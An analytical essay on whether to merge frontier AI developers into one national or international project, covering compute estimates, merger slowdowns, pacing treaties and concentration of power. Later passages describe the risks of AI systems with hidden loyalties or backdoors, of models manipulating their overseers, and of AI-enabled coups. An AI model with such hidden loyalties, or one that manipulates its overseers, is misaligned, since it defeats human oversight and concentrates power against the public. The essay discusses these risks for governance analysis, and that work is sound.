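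Their main estimate is a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 500 times the compute they attribute to Grok 3, the largest model at the time, and 10,000 times that of GPT-4. An earlier Epoch AI report examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until runs reached 3 × 10^29 FLOP around 2030. A national project would reach roughly that size about two years sooner.

Berg and Ho estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 GW. Power companies were already planning to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could give the project priority access to it. Alternatively, the government could expand a large data-centre site already under development and take electricity from nearby plants. This would require less than 3% of Texas's generating capacity for the Abilene site, or about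 6% of Pennsylvania's for the Homer City site.

The 7.4 GW estimate may be too low. With the server power and cooling overhead that Berg and Ho assume, 27 million actual H100s would draw about 38 GW. Newer chips do the same work with much less electricity, which explains part of the difference. But Berg and Ho also list 40% utilisation among the assumptions behind their estimate, and they may have reduced the power in proportion. If so, the reduction is too large, because a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic can still draw most of its rated power. Removing it would raise the requirement to 18.5 GW, more than twice the planned gas capacity. The project could still spread the run over several sites, and Berg and Ho treated a single site as the worst case.

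### Where the two years come from

Berg and Ho found that Apollo-level spending would roughly match what American companies would spend on Nvidia's chips anyway if the trend continued, so the extra two years do not come from extra money. The project they describe would mostly take over chips that the companies were going to buy.

Consolidation accounts for about one year of the gain. When compute grows fourfold a year, multiplying the leader's compute by four or five equals a year or slightly more of growth. Berg and Ho expected this gain even if the government could not speed up the supply of electricity.

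Two years of growth at that rate is a factor of 16, so consolidation leaves a factor of about 3.6 unexplained. Most of that probably comes from using every chip for one training run, since companies normally reserve many of their chips for experiments and customers. The lower-precision arithmetic may account for some of the rest.

Gaining the second year would slow the project's software progress much more than gaining the first, because for 100 days the project would have no chips left for experiments or for running AI researchers. A single company could commit all its own chips in the same way without a merger, so the one-year figure is the better estimate of what consolidation adds.

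The gains are smaller when measured in AI progress. If software improves threefold a year, 4.5 times as much compute is worth about seven months of progress, and 16 times as much is worth about thirteen. Pooling research could make up the difference over time, but only if the project kept enough chips free for experiments.

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP may or may not produce AGI, depending on how much compute AGI requires. At the same rate of software progress, seven years of improvements would make the run equivalent to about 4 × 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is more than the lower of the two median requirements Davidson tried, 10^31, and far less than the higher one, 10^36. If the higher requirement is right, the merged project would still need more than three years of progress at the ordinary rate.

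Berg and Ho acknowledged that they had assumed ample money and political support, and that power was the only other physical constraint they had examined. They cautioned that a war over Taiwan might prompt a national project but also cut off its supply of chips, and that such large purchases could push up prices. Developers also need time for smaller experiments and test runs before they scale up, which Berg and Ho suggested was partly why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. Such delays could be serious for a project attempting a 500-fold jump in less than three years. However, Berg and Ho's analysis may understate the computing power available to a project, because it left out Google's own chips, which made up around a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

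### What has changed since July 2025

The end of 2027 is no longer realistic, because Berg and Ho counted on about three years of coordinated spending and the American companies are still separate in December 2026. If companies have kept buying chips at the projected rate, a project that began now could take over most of the hardware, but it would have about a year to merge the companies, connect the sites and prepare the run. The comparison with Grok 3 is also out of date, because that model came out in February 2025.

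Political support has been weaker than Berg and Ho assumed. They cited the Department of Energy's comparisons to the Manhattan Project as a sign that a national project was becoming more likely, but those comparisons led to Genesis. The $1.2 billion that Congress refused was about half a percent of one year's spending in Berg and Ho's estimate. In October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, but Stan reports that it has no statutory authority (*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It therefore could not order companies to merge.

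The government has meanwhile started to help the separate companies with power and permits. The administration's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, lists a July 2025 order that speeds up federal permitting for data centres. The Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* describes plans for private data centres and power plants on the department's land, and a programme to build large grid projects faster. To the extent that these measures work, the companies will get some of the benefits of a national project without merging, and a later merger would add less.

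A 4.5-fold increase in training compute would save more time if compute were growing more slowly. It would save thirteen months if compute grew fourfold a year, as Berg and Ho assumed, but about fifteen if compute grew only as fast as the stock of chips in the figures from Cunningham and colleagues.

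## The case that one merged project would be slower

Berg and Ho's estimate that consolidation saves about a year assumes that a merged project would use the pooled chips as effectively as the separate companies did. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson question this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expect pooled compute to speed up American AI, but they expect a merged project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative. They could not tell which effect would be larger.

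Critics of a merger describe several kinds of slowdown. A difficult transition causes a one-time delay of months. Poor management and heavy rules lower the rate of progress, because the project gets less out of the same staff and chips. A project that tries fewer approaches may miss a breakthrough and have to wait for the next one.

### Management

An AI company makes thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments get chips and when to abandon a failing training run. Merging five companies would make everyone depend on the same managers, so the best-run company could no longer pull ahead.

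Suppose management quality follows a bell curve, and each standard deviation of improvement makes research 1.5 times as fast. The best of five companies is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so it works about 1.6 times as fast as an average one with the same resources. If that company is the leader, and a merger quadruples its research input but leaves it with average managers, a twelve-month takeoff shrinks to 9.6 months, rather than the six it would take with the leader's own managers (with λ = 0.5). If the leader was already learning half of what its rivals discovered, the same merger raises its research input only 1.6-fold, and takeoff lengthens to about fifteen months.

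Before AI takes over research, the slowdown in software progress from worse management is temporary, as is the speedup from a merger. If research input grows 3.4-fold a year, software in this example ends up about nine months behind where it would have been under better management.

Putting the best-run company's managers in charge of the merged project could be difficult, because outsiders may not know which company that is and the other companies would lobby for their own people. Those managers might also struggle, since running a project several times larger is a different job. Mistakes would be harder to notice without a domestic competitor for comparison.

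The best evidence on whether a project's size or its skill matters more comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). It compared the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

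Compute mattered so much partly because it grew so much, which weakens the apparent advantage of the larger project. The best model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start, while a merger would multiply the leader's compute by four or five. Some differences in efficiency were larger than the gain from a merger. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

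A skilled lab could therefore plausibly beat one with four times its compute. It is less clear that the skill comes from management. Efficiency varies widely within companies, which suggests that the same managers can produce both efficient and inefficient models. Some of this variation may also reflect models built for different purposes. Mertens and colleagues measured how efficiently companies trained models, which may differ from how fast they make discoveries.

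### Separate bets

When nobody knows which approach will work, separate companies can place separate bets. Suppose five companies each try a different approach, each with an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

Now suppose a merged project backs only two approaches, and better funding raises the chance of each to 30%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

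1 − 0.7^2 = 51%

The merged project's funding would have to raise each attempt's chance of success to 43% to match the five companies. Without that increase, if each attempt takes a year and a failed round is followed by another with the same odds, the companies succeed after 1.5 years on average and the merged project after two, a delay of nearly six months caused by making fewer attempts at once.

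Officials might also back the wrong approach. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, compares AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996 and recalls later headlines that treated Yahoo and MySpace as unbeatable.

However, the example exaggerates how much the companies' approaches differ. The leading companies all build large language models with broadly similar methods. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) shows why competitors choose projects that are too similar when the winner takes most of the reward. The public gains little from a second success, but a company that succeeds alongside a rival still has a chance at the reward. Each company therefore has too little reason to look for an approach that would work when its rival's fails.

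If an approach works either for everyone who tries it or for nobody, five companies that try only three approaches between them have a 49% chance of success, slightly lower than the merged project's. They need to try at least four approaches to do better.

One project can also run several approaches at once. Scherer (2011) recounts in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that the American atomic bomb programme began with five ways of making bomb material and took four into production. He also describes an example by the economist Richard Nelson, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype takes 20 months and has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design. A good design then needs another 20 months of work, and a poor one needs another 50. The fighter takes 58 months on average with one prototype and 50.8 months with two. Two prototypes also cost slightly less overall, because the Air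 Force is more likely to have at least one good design.

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel projects when the advance sought is large, the best route is uncertain and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. In his example, a single customer pays for both prototypes, so trying different approaches does not require separate owners. AI research meets the first two conditions. Small experiments also meet the cost condition, but frontier training runs do not.

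A merged project could test many ideas at small scale, but trying several at full scale would use up the compute it had pooled. If it divided its chips among five equal training runs, each run would be about the size that an average company could manage alone. Unlike separate companies, it could move chips from failing teams to promising ones, but this would be an advantage only if its managers did not cut off their favourite team's competitors too soon.

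### The transition

A merger would interrupt work that is already moving quickly. Google trains its AI on chips it designs, while many of its rivals use Nvidia's, and each company has its own training software. Engineers would have to adapt that software or run several incompatible systems. Managers would have to decide which training runs to stop and who reports to whom.

Security clearances could delay hiring. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), a standard government background check can take months or years. By one measure, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, and the government might be unable to clear many of them. Others might leave, even if an exclusive project closed off frontier work elsewhere in the country. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, predicted that top engineers would join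 a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota.

If research ran at half speed for a year, the project would lose six months of progress. That is almost as much as the seven months it would initially gain from having 4.5 times as much compute. Merging just before takeoff could bring a larger gain, but a halt at that point would also do more harm. If pooling cut takeoff from twelve months to six, a six-month halt would cancel the whole gain.

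The companies could keep working while the government cleared staff and built secure sites. This would reduce the time lost in the transition but delay the benefits of pooling.

Clearances might not have to cover everyone, because most staff do not need to work directly with the weights of frontier models (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting weights, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups that do.

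Research ideas are harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, including Nevo, 2026) points out that ideas exist in conversations, documents and people's heads, so protecting them restricts daily work more. The physically isolated facilities it describes for the highest level of protection can take years to complete. A project that only had to protect its weights might get through the transition fairly quickly, but many supporters of a merger want the merged project to protect its ideas from China as well.

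### State control

A government-run project could also remain slow after the transition. Adam Thierer argues against both full nationalisation and partial government ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He wrote it in June 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies.

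Thierer argues that officials would decide which companies to support and which technical solutions to develop, whereas companies now find out which solutions work by trying them. Reviews and licences would slow experiments, and companies would put more effort into pleasing politicians. As an example of political pressure, Thierer cites the Trump administration's use of the government's special stake in the Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel partnership to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. An AI project under similar pressure might build a data centre where a senator wanted jobs instead of where electricity was available.

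Most of Thierer's evidence comes from established industries. One of the main examples is airline regulation. The economist Alfred Kahn concluded that the government should abolish the board that set routes and prices because it was so beholden to the airlines. An urgent research project with one goal might work differently. Thierer does not estimate how much slower AI would become. Partial ownership could leave the companies separate.

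Government procurement and hiring could also slow a merged project. TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) summarises an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that governments have a poor record with advanced software and cannot easily match the tens of millions of dollars that top researchers earn. The government could avoid some of these problems by letting contractors hire and buy for the project, and by requiring suppliers to fill its orders first.

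Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point to a long American history of public support for technology, from space to telecommunications. Their aim is AI that serves democratic values, not faster AI, but this history weakens the claim that government involvement always holds technology back.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter limits on AI companies' power, shares some of the free-market side's doubts about monopoly. It argues that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive. This objection would also apply to a privately owned merged project.

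Secrecy between teams could slow a merged project the most, because it works directly against pooling. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for research ideas. At the second, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The fourth adds networks with no outside connection and bans externally hosted AI coding assistants. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The researchers call this particularly challenging for AI because work in the field often requires combining ideas from several areas. The experts they consulted disagreed about whether strict security was worth its drawbacks, but even those who favoured it generally agreed that the drawbacks were serious.

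If a merger turns the companies into compartments and the leader's old team still learns half of what the others discover, pooling adds nothing to that team's research. If the team does 25% of the field's research and the share of the others' discoveries it learns drops from half to a quarter, its research input falls from 62.5 units to 43.75, and its software progress slows by about 16% (with λ = 0.5). The merged project would still have more compute for training, and a small group with access to every compartment could combine the results, although the fifth level rules out such a group for the most sensitive work.

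Lighter rules might protect the project without slowing it as much. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for defending AI data centres against the most capable states, and they want such standards to be "productivity-optimised". Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the government might impose strict secrecy on separate companies too. The companies would then face many of the same burdens and learn less from each other, so a merger would compare more favourably.

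### When AI does most of the research

Losing staff in the transition would matter much less once AI did most of the research. AI systems would not leave for startups, and they could rewrite much of the merged labs' incompatible software. The project would still have to get security clearances for its remaining human staff and secure its buildings, and a month's delay would mean more lost progress than when humans did most of the research.

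The management argument would probably weaken too. As AI systems took over the choice of experiments, more of a lab's research skill would be in its models. A merged project could test the models it inherited and use the best, which is easier than working out which company has the best managers. But people would still decide the project's goals and how to divide its chips between research and other uses.

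Automating AI research could increase or reduce the variety of approaches a merged project tries. With thousands of automated researchers, it could explore many approaches at once, as far as its chips allowed. But if the researchers were all copies of one model, they might share blind spots, and thousands of attempts could amount to only a few independent ones. Five companies with different models might try a wider range of approaches. A merged project could keep several models in use, though managers would be tempted to give all the chips to whichever scored highest.

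Once AIs do the research, secrecy rules designed for people would be less of a burden, since the AIs can run inside a sealed data centre. Restricting each AI to the information it needs for its own work would still limit what they could learn from one another. Political control could slow progress more than before, because research would speed up but officials' decisions would not. Four approvals that took a month each would add four months to a takeoff that would otherwise take a year.

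## The case for a joint international project that controls the pace

Supporters of an international AGI project want it to be able to slow down. In their view, today's companies would keep going even if most of them thought the next step too dangerous, because each fears being overtaken. A project with no competitors could use its pooled chips to go faster than any company does now, but it could also stop for six months to study a worrying result without losing its lead.

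Competition already weakens developers' promises to stop. According to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the leading developers have published danger thresholds at which they would halt, but Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could set one threshold and keep to it.

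Having several developers makes a breakthrough more likely, but it also raises the chance that one of them continues when it should stop. Suppose each of five companies has an 80% chance of judging a system too risky to develop further. If they judge independently, all five stop only 0.8^5 ≈ 33% of the time, whereas a single project with equally cautious managers stops 80% of the time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of this problem in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. It is known as the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer decides for everyone. Real companies would see much of the same evidence, so they would agree more often than in this example.

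A merged project could also slow down without stopping, by moving chips to safety research. In the earlier example, quadrupling the chips cuts a twelve-month takeoff to six months. If the project gave half of its chips to safety, takeoff would last about eight and a half months. If it gave three quarters, takeoff would last twelve months, the same as if the leading company had used all of its own chips to make AI more capable.

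### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from training runs above a set amount of compute, and cloud providers, which already track the size of the runs they host, would enforce the ban. The suggested limit was 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, then the best model, so companies could not have done another training run of that size. Specialised AI, such as systems for medical imaging or fraud detection, would still be allowed.

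MAGIC would begin with models at about GPT-4's level and look for designs that its scientists could understand and keep within limits. It would move on to more capable systems only after it had matched existing abilities with a system it could prove safe. If the proof failed, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. In a takeoff model, this rule would hold the rate of progress at zero until safety research caught up, however many chips the project had.

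Hausenloy and colleagues argue that testing finished systems comes too late, because an AI might become dangerous during training. Someone has to watch the training run and be ready to abort it, which they think requires a central facility. They acknowledge that centralising safety research could make it less inventive. They suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though a network would be harder to secure and control.

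They do not address whether countries would agree to any of this. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first impose national bans, which could then become the basis of a treaty. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) likewise pairs MAGIC with a worldwide cap on compute, which would remove competitors so that MAGIC's researchers would not be in a race. Without the cap, MAGIC would be a slow laboratory competing with others.

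### An Intelsat for AGI

A country that leads in AI would give up a great deal by joining MAGIC. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, tries to make joining attractive to the United States by leaving it in charge of most decisions. MacAskill took the structure from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) prefers this precedent to CERN or the Manhattan Project because people would probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. (MacAskill sets a high bar for AGI: it must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts.)

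The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries on which the chip industry depends: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy shares. Members would have to ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP outside the project unless the project approved them and could check that the resulting AI would not automate much of AI research.

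The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for much larger training runs than those companies fund now. Members would share the profits in proportion to their investment. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would also get some of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

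Members would vote in proportion to their shares, and the United States would hold 52%, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, so the United States could block any major decision but could pass one only with nearly all of them or with votes from later members.

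Under these rules, stopping would be easier than releasing a new model. The draft treaty does not list a pause in training among the major decisions, so the United States could order one by itself. Leaders of the other founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. MacAskill suspects the United States might refuse this, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. The other founders would have less influence over the project's speed while it was running, although its policy for scaling up safely would need two-thirds of the votes.

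MacAskill thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. He would rather have the extra time once AI can do research, because far more researchers would then be available to work on safety. This favours a project that starts fast and slows down later, which is the opposite of MAGIC.

He has since become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that a software intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Either would make the breathing space less valuable without reducing the project's bureaucracy or concentration of power.

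### Restricting only AI that does AI research

MAGIC and the Intelsat plan both limit training runs by size, which would block helpful systems along with dangerous ones. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a narrower monopoly. It would cover only large training runs meant to produce AI that could automate AI research or chip design, or create something catastrophic such as an engineered pathogen.

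The proposal singles out AI research because automating it could set off a software intelligence explosion. If the ban worked, any explosion would happen inside the project, and companies elsewhere would improve their AI at roughly the speed of their human researchers.

Meanwhile, governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to speed up AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation. Officials could then use these systems to keep up with whatever the project built. Other countries would have less reason to race, since they would still get many of the benefits of advanced AI.

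Governments could enforce the monopoly by requiring a licence for every large training run. A less restrictive but riskier option is to let companies train what they like and punish any that produce a forbidden system. Few companies can afford such runs, so the project could place supervisors inside each one. The note compares the rule to laws against fraud, which work even though they cannot describe every kind of fraud in advance.

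This comparison is less convincing now that AI companies use their own products for research. By June 2026, Anthropic's models were already writing most of the code added to its codebase, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A coding assistant for banks can also write code for AI experiments, so a strict rule would ban some of the companies' most useful products, while a loose one would let automated research continue outside the project. The note itself raises the concern that outsiders could retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work.

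### Two versions of a CERN for AI

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes building up to a monopoly gradually, in four steps. Companies and countries would first design secure chips and data centres together. They would then pool their safety research and agree on how to proceed, next build AI well beyond human ability, and finally distribute its benefits around the world. To build trust, one company might contribute 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%.

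Brundage expects progress to speed up at the third step. The project would move chips from safety research to capabilities, pool more compute than any company has alone, and combine the companies' secrets, which only partly overlap. He puts security first because someone could otherwise steal the results and use them recklessly. A large lead would then let the project take its time, since a small competitor could not catch up even by ignoring safety.

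If the project still had not solved safety by the third step, it could slow down, but only while outside developers were too weak to catch up. A country with a secret project could also vote to slow the joint one while its own caught up, so Brundage suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also spoken of an international CERN for AI, in which scientists would take the last steps to AGI together. He said in January 2026 that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be useless unless the rest of the world agreed to at least minimum standards.

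Hassabis's July 2026 plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes an American standards body rather than a joint laboratory. The body would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers in the United States. Companies would give it their most capable models to test up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the American market. If the situation became serious enough, it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

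Only that last power would affect takeoff. Tests before release would not slow a company that kept its best model to itself and used it for research. Hassabis does not explain how the standards body would make companies slow down or catch one that cheated.

### Laboratories alongside the companies

Many proposals for a CERN for AI would leave AI companies free to continue developing AI. An essay from the think tank Chatham House considers an international centre for safety research with its own computers. Such a centre would probably not control the most capable AI, and it would depend on the companies for access to their models. If it found a serious danger, it could warn the companies, but they would decide whether to stop.

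A shared laboratory that builds frontier AI doesn't increase control over the pace if companies keep building frontier AI too. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, aims to spare other countries the choice between depending on American or Chinese AI and falling behind. Like the European catch-up plan, its plan could add a competitor to the race.

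A non-exclusive project could become exclusive later. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies begin with a pilot, invest more if it goes well, and then absorb the remaining projects. They would seek agreements with adversaries only after that. Belfield calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable" and compares the allied project to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. The allied project would have little control over the pace until it absorbed the other Western developers, and it would still have to take China into account afterwards.

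### Would an inspectorate be better?

Some advocates of an AI treaty consider proposals for a "CERN for AI" a distraction. They argue that a new public laboratory would start far behind the companies and do little for safety, and that a merger including the companies would be politically unrealistic. In their view, the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. They want countries to agree on red lines first and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Chatham House also warns that a laboratory focused on technical fixes could distract from regulation, and suggests that the IAEA might be a better model.

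Supporters of an exclusive project can reply that it would need inspectors anyway, because it would have to find forbidden training runs to keep its monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues say that an auditing body could complement MAGIC, and Belfield proposes an inspectorate and a non-proliferation treaty alongside the allied project. Joint work on secure chips, the first step in Brundage's plan, would also produce devices that inspectors could use, such as location trackers.

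A joint project would also give the world a way to move beyond the compute limit. If inspectors held every company to the same limit and governments then raised it, the companies would race towards the new one. An exclusive project could go first and stop if it found a problem.

The critics are right that a shared laboratory does not control the pace. They also have a point about exclusive projects, because most of the slowdown comes from the ban on outside development. Countries that could enforce such a ban could slow every company without merging any of them. Under one such plan, in Forethought's series, the United States would respond to AI crossing agreed thresholds by pausing frontier development for a month and inviting other countries to draft treaties. Pooling matters more after the pause, when someone has to decide how to continue.

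### The calls for pacing in 2026

In 2026, AI companies and their staff began asking for a way to slow down, but most did not ask for a merger. In June, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist called in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) for an international organisation that would coordinate the leading developers and make it possible to slow them when necessary. They also wrote that a small number of institutions should not control most of AI's capability, a position that would be hard to reconcile with an exclusive project. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman later proposed an American-led forum modelled on the IAEA, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases.

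In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan reports that experts see a need for government-backed checks because no company can credibly slow down alone.

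Pachocki went further in September, when he said that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* (Mitchell, 2026). He called for voluntary slowdowns and for shared safety thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI then promised to push for global standards on when development should slow or stop.

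In a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), state lawmakers asked the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government. Such an agreement could conflict with antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. Brundage notes that the law makes no exception for safety and suspects that a joint project would need special permission from governments.

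### What a project would need in order to slow down

A project can pause safely only while nobody outside it is about to catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If an American-led project stopped, its lead could last longer than seven months, because China would have less to copy as it caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) includes this effect in a model of a pause between rival countries.

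For example, suppose half of China's progress comes from its own research and half from American discoveries, and the American half shrinks in proportion as the gap closes. China would then catch up after 14 × ln 2 ≈ 9.7 months. If pooling had first put the project a year further ahead, catching up would take about 26 months.

However, a rival may keep adding chips during a pause. Gan shows that it would then need less and less time to secretly reach the frontier where development paused, leaving other countries less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last until month 18.9. A joint project that included the rival and controlled new chips could last longer, because the rival would have fewer chips for a secret effort.

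Inspectors would have to find that secret effort, and better software would make it easier to hide. The Intelsat plan would limit runs to 10^27 FLOP, which would occupy about 140,000 H100s for 100 days at the chip speed and precision Berg and Ho assumed. If software kept improving threefold a year, about 5,000 H100s could achieve the same result three years later. To keep the limit equally strict, the project would have to lower it to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors would have to watch many more data centres.

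For this reason, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) restricts research as well as chips. Research is harder to inspect, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier. Inspectors could focus on those people and on large clusters of chips. Watching people would reveal less once AI did the research. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let someone build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a monopoly would delay this but could not last indefinitely.

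The project's leaders would also have to be willing to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse describes rules that would make this easier in a project run by the US government. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior officials. Before the project trained a model or used it for research, the technical team would have to present evidence that this was safe, and a large majority of the board, such as two-thirds, would have to agree.

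The board might still accept weak evidence out of fear of a rival. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. If the same officials ran an exclusive project, it might use its freedom to go faster, and it would face no pressure from a more cautious developer.

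Leaders would also need a rule for resuming development. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending its restrictions altogether. He recommends that an AI agreement begin with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a frontier data centre.

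## The case for keeping several projects to limit concentration of power

An exclusive project that could stop frontier development would also decide who can use the most capable AI. Hadshar and Davidson lean against a merger mainly for this reason in their Forethought paper (updated March 2025). They expect a merged project to have far more power than any single company would, and they doubt that anyone has found a reliable way to restrain it.

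They use "centralising" to mean either merging all the Western developers or shutting down every one except the leader. "Western" mostly means American, because they assume AGI will arrive too soon for anyone outside the United States and China to build it first. Strict regulation of several companies does not count as centralising, even if a regulator must approve each large training run, because no single project would have sole control of the technology.

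### How a merger would concentrate power

A merger would remove the organisations best able to catch the project doing something wrong. Today, engineers at one AI company can test a competitor's model, and their employer has a commercial reason to publicise anything embarrassing they find. Hadshar and Davidson worry especially about secret loyalties, hidden biases that make an AI favour its developers or some other small group. Such an AI might give officials slightly slanted advice, or contain a backdoor that only the group knows how to use. Few people outside the leading developers have the skills to detect secret loyalties.

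This check is already limited, because competitors can't test the models a company keeps for its own research. Hadshar and Davidson also concede that competition could help someone plotting to seize power, since a chief executive in a fierce race has an excuse for skipping safeguards.

A merger would also weaken the pressure to sell good systems. Companies with competitors have to offer their best models quickly and at a reasonable price, or they lose customers. A monopoly could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the best for itself. Businesses, courts, newspapers and opposition parties would then have much weaker AI than the project they were trying to hold to account.

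Finally, a merger would tie the project more closely to the president. Hadshar and Davidson expect the US government to work closely with AI developers however many there are. But the president's time is limited, so a single project would get more attention than any one of several would. It would also gain access to the government's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. A president who wanted to misuse AI would need the cooperation of one set of managers instead of five.

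Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because the benefits of a merger are probably too small to justify the danger. Regulation could limit reckless racing between American companies, and competition sometimes improves safety, for instance when companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. They also doubt that a merger would do much to keep the United States ahead of China. However, they call the paper a rough research note and say it is very unclear whether they are right.

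Their conclusion depends partly on how likely they think misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. They put the chance below 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many other estimates. Someone who put it at 50% could accept everything they say about power and still prefer a merger, if one cautious project seemed more likely to avoid that catastrophe.

They also think the quality of governance matters more than the number of projects, so an accountable monopoly could be better than five badly regulated companies. But an accountable monopoly and well-regulated companies both require a competent government, so a country that could not regulate five companies well would probably not run one project well either.

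### AI and coups

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the extreme case where one country, one company or even one person ends up with almost all power in the world. It cites work by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar on whether a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Automated armed forces would remove much of that obstacle, because whoever controlled the AI would control them.

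A company or country at the frontier could also gain power without force. It could file broad patents on an unprecedented scale, or use its temporary influence to shape regulations that would keep it on top. Cyberattacks would be especially tempting against an automated army, because a successful attacker could take control of it, not just disable it.

If five companies have similar AI, a group that captures one of them still faces the other four and all their customers. After a merger, capturing one organisation could be enough to seize power. But five companies also have five chief executives who might be tempted to attempt a coup. These extra candidates add little risk if a coup requires a large lead over everyone else, because none of them has that lead, but they add a lot of risk if it requires only very capable AI and a weak government.

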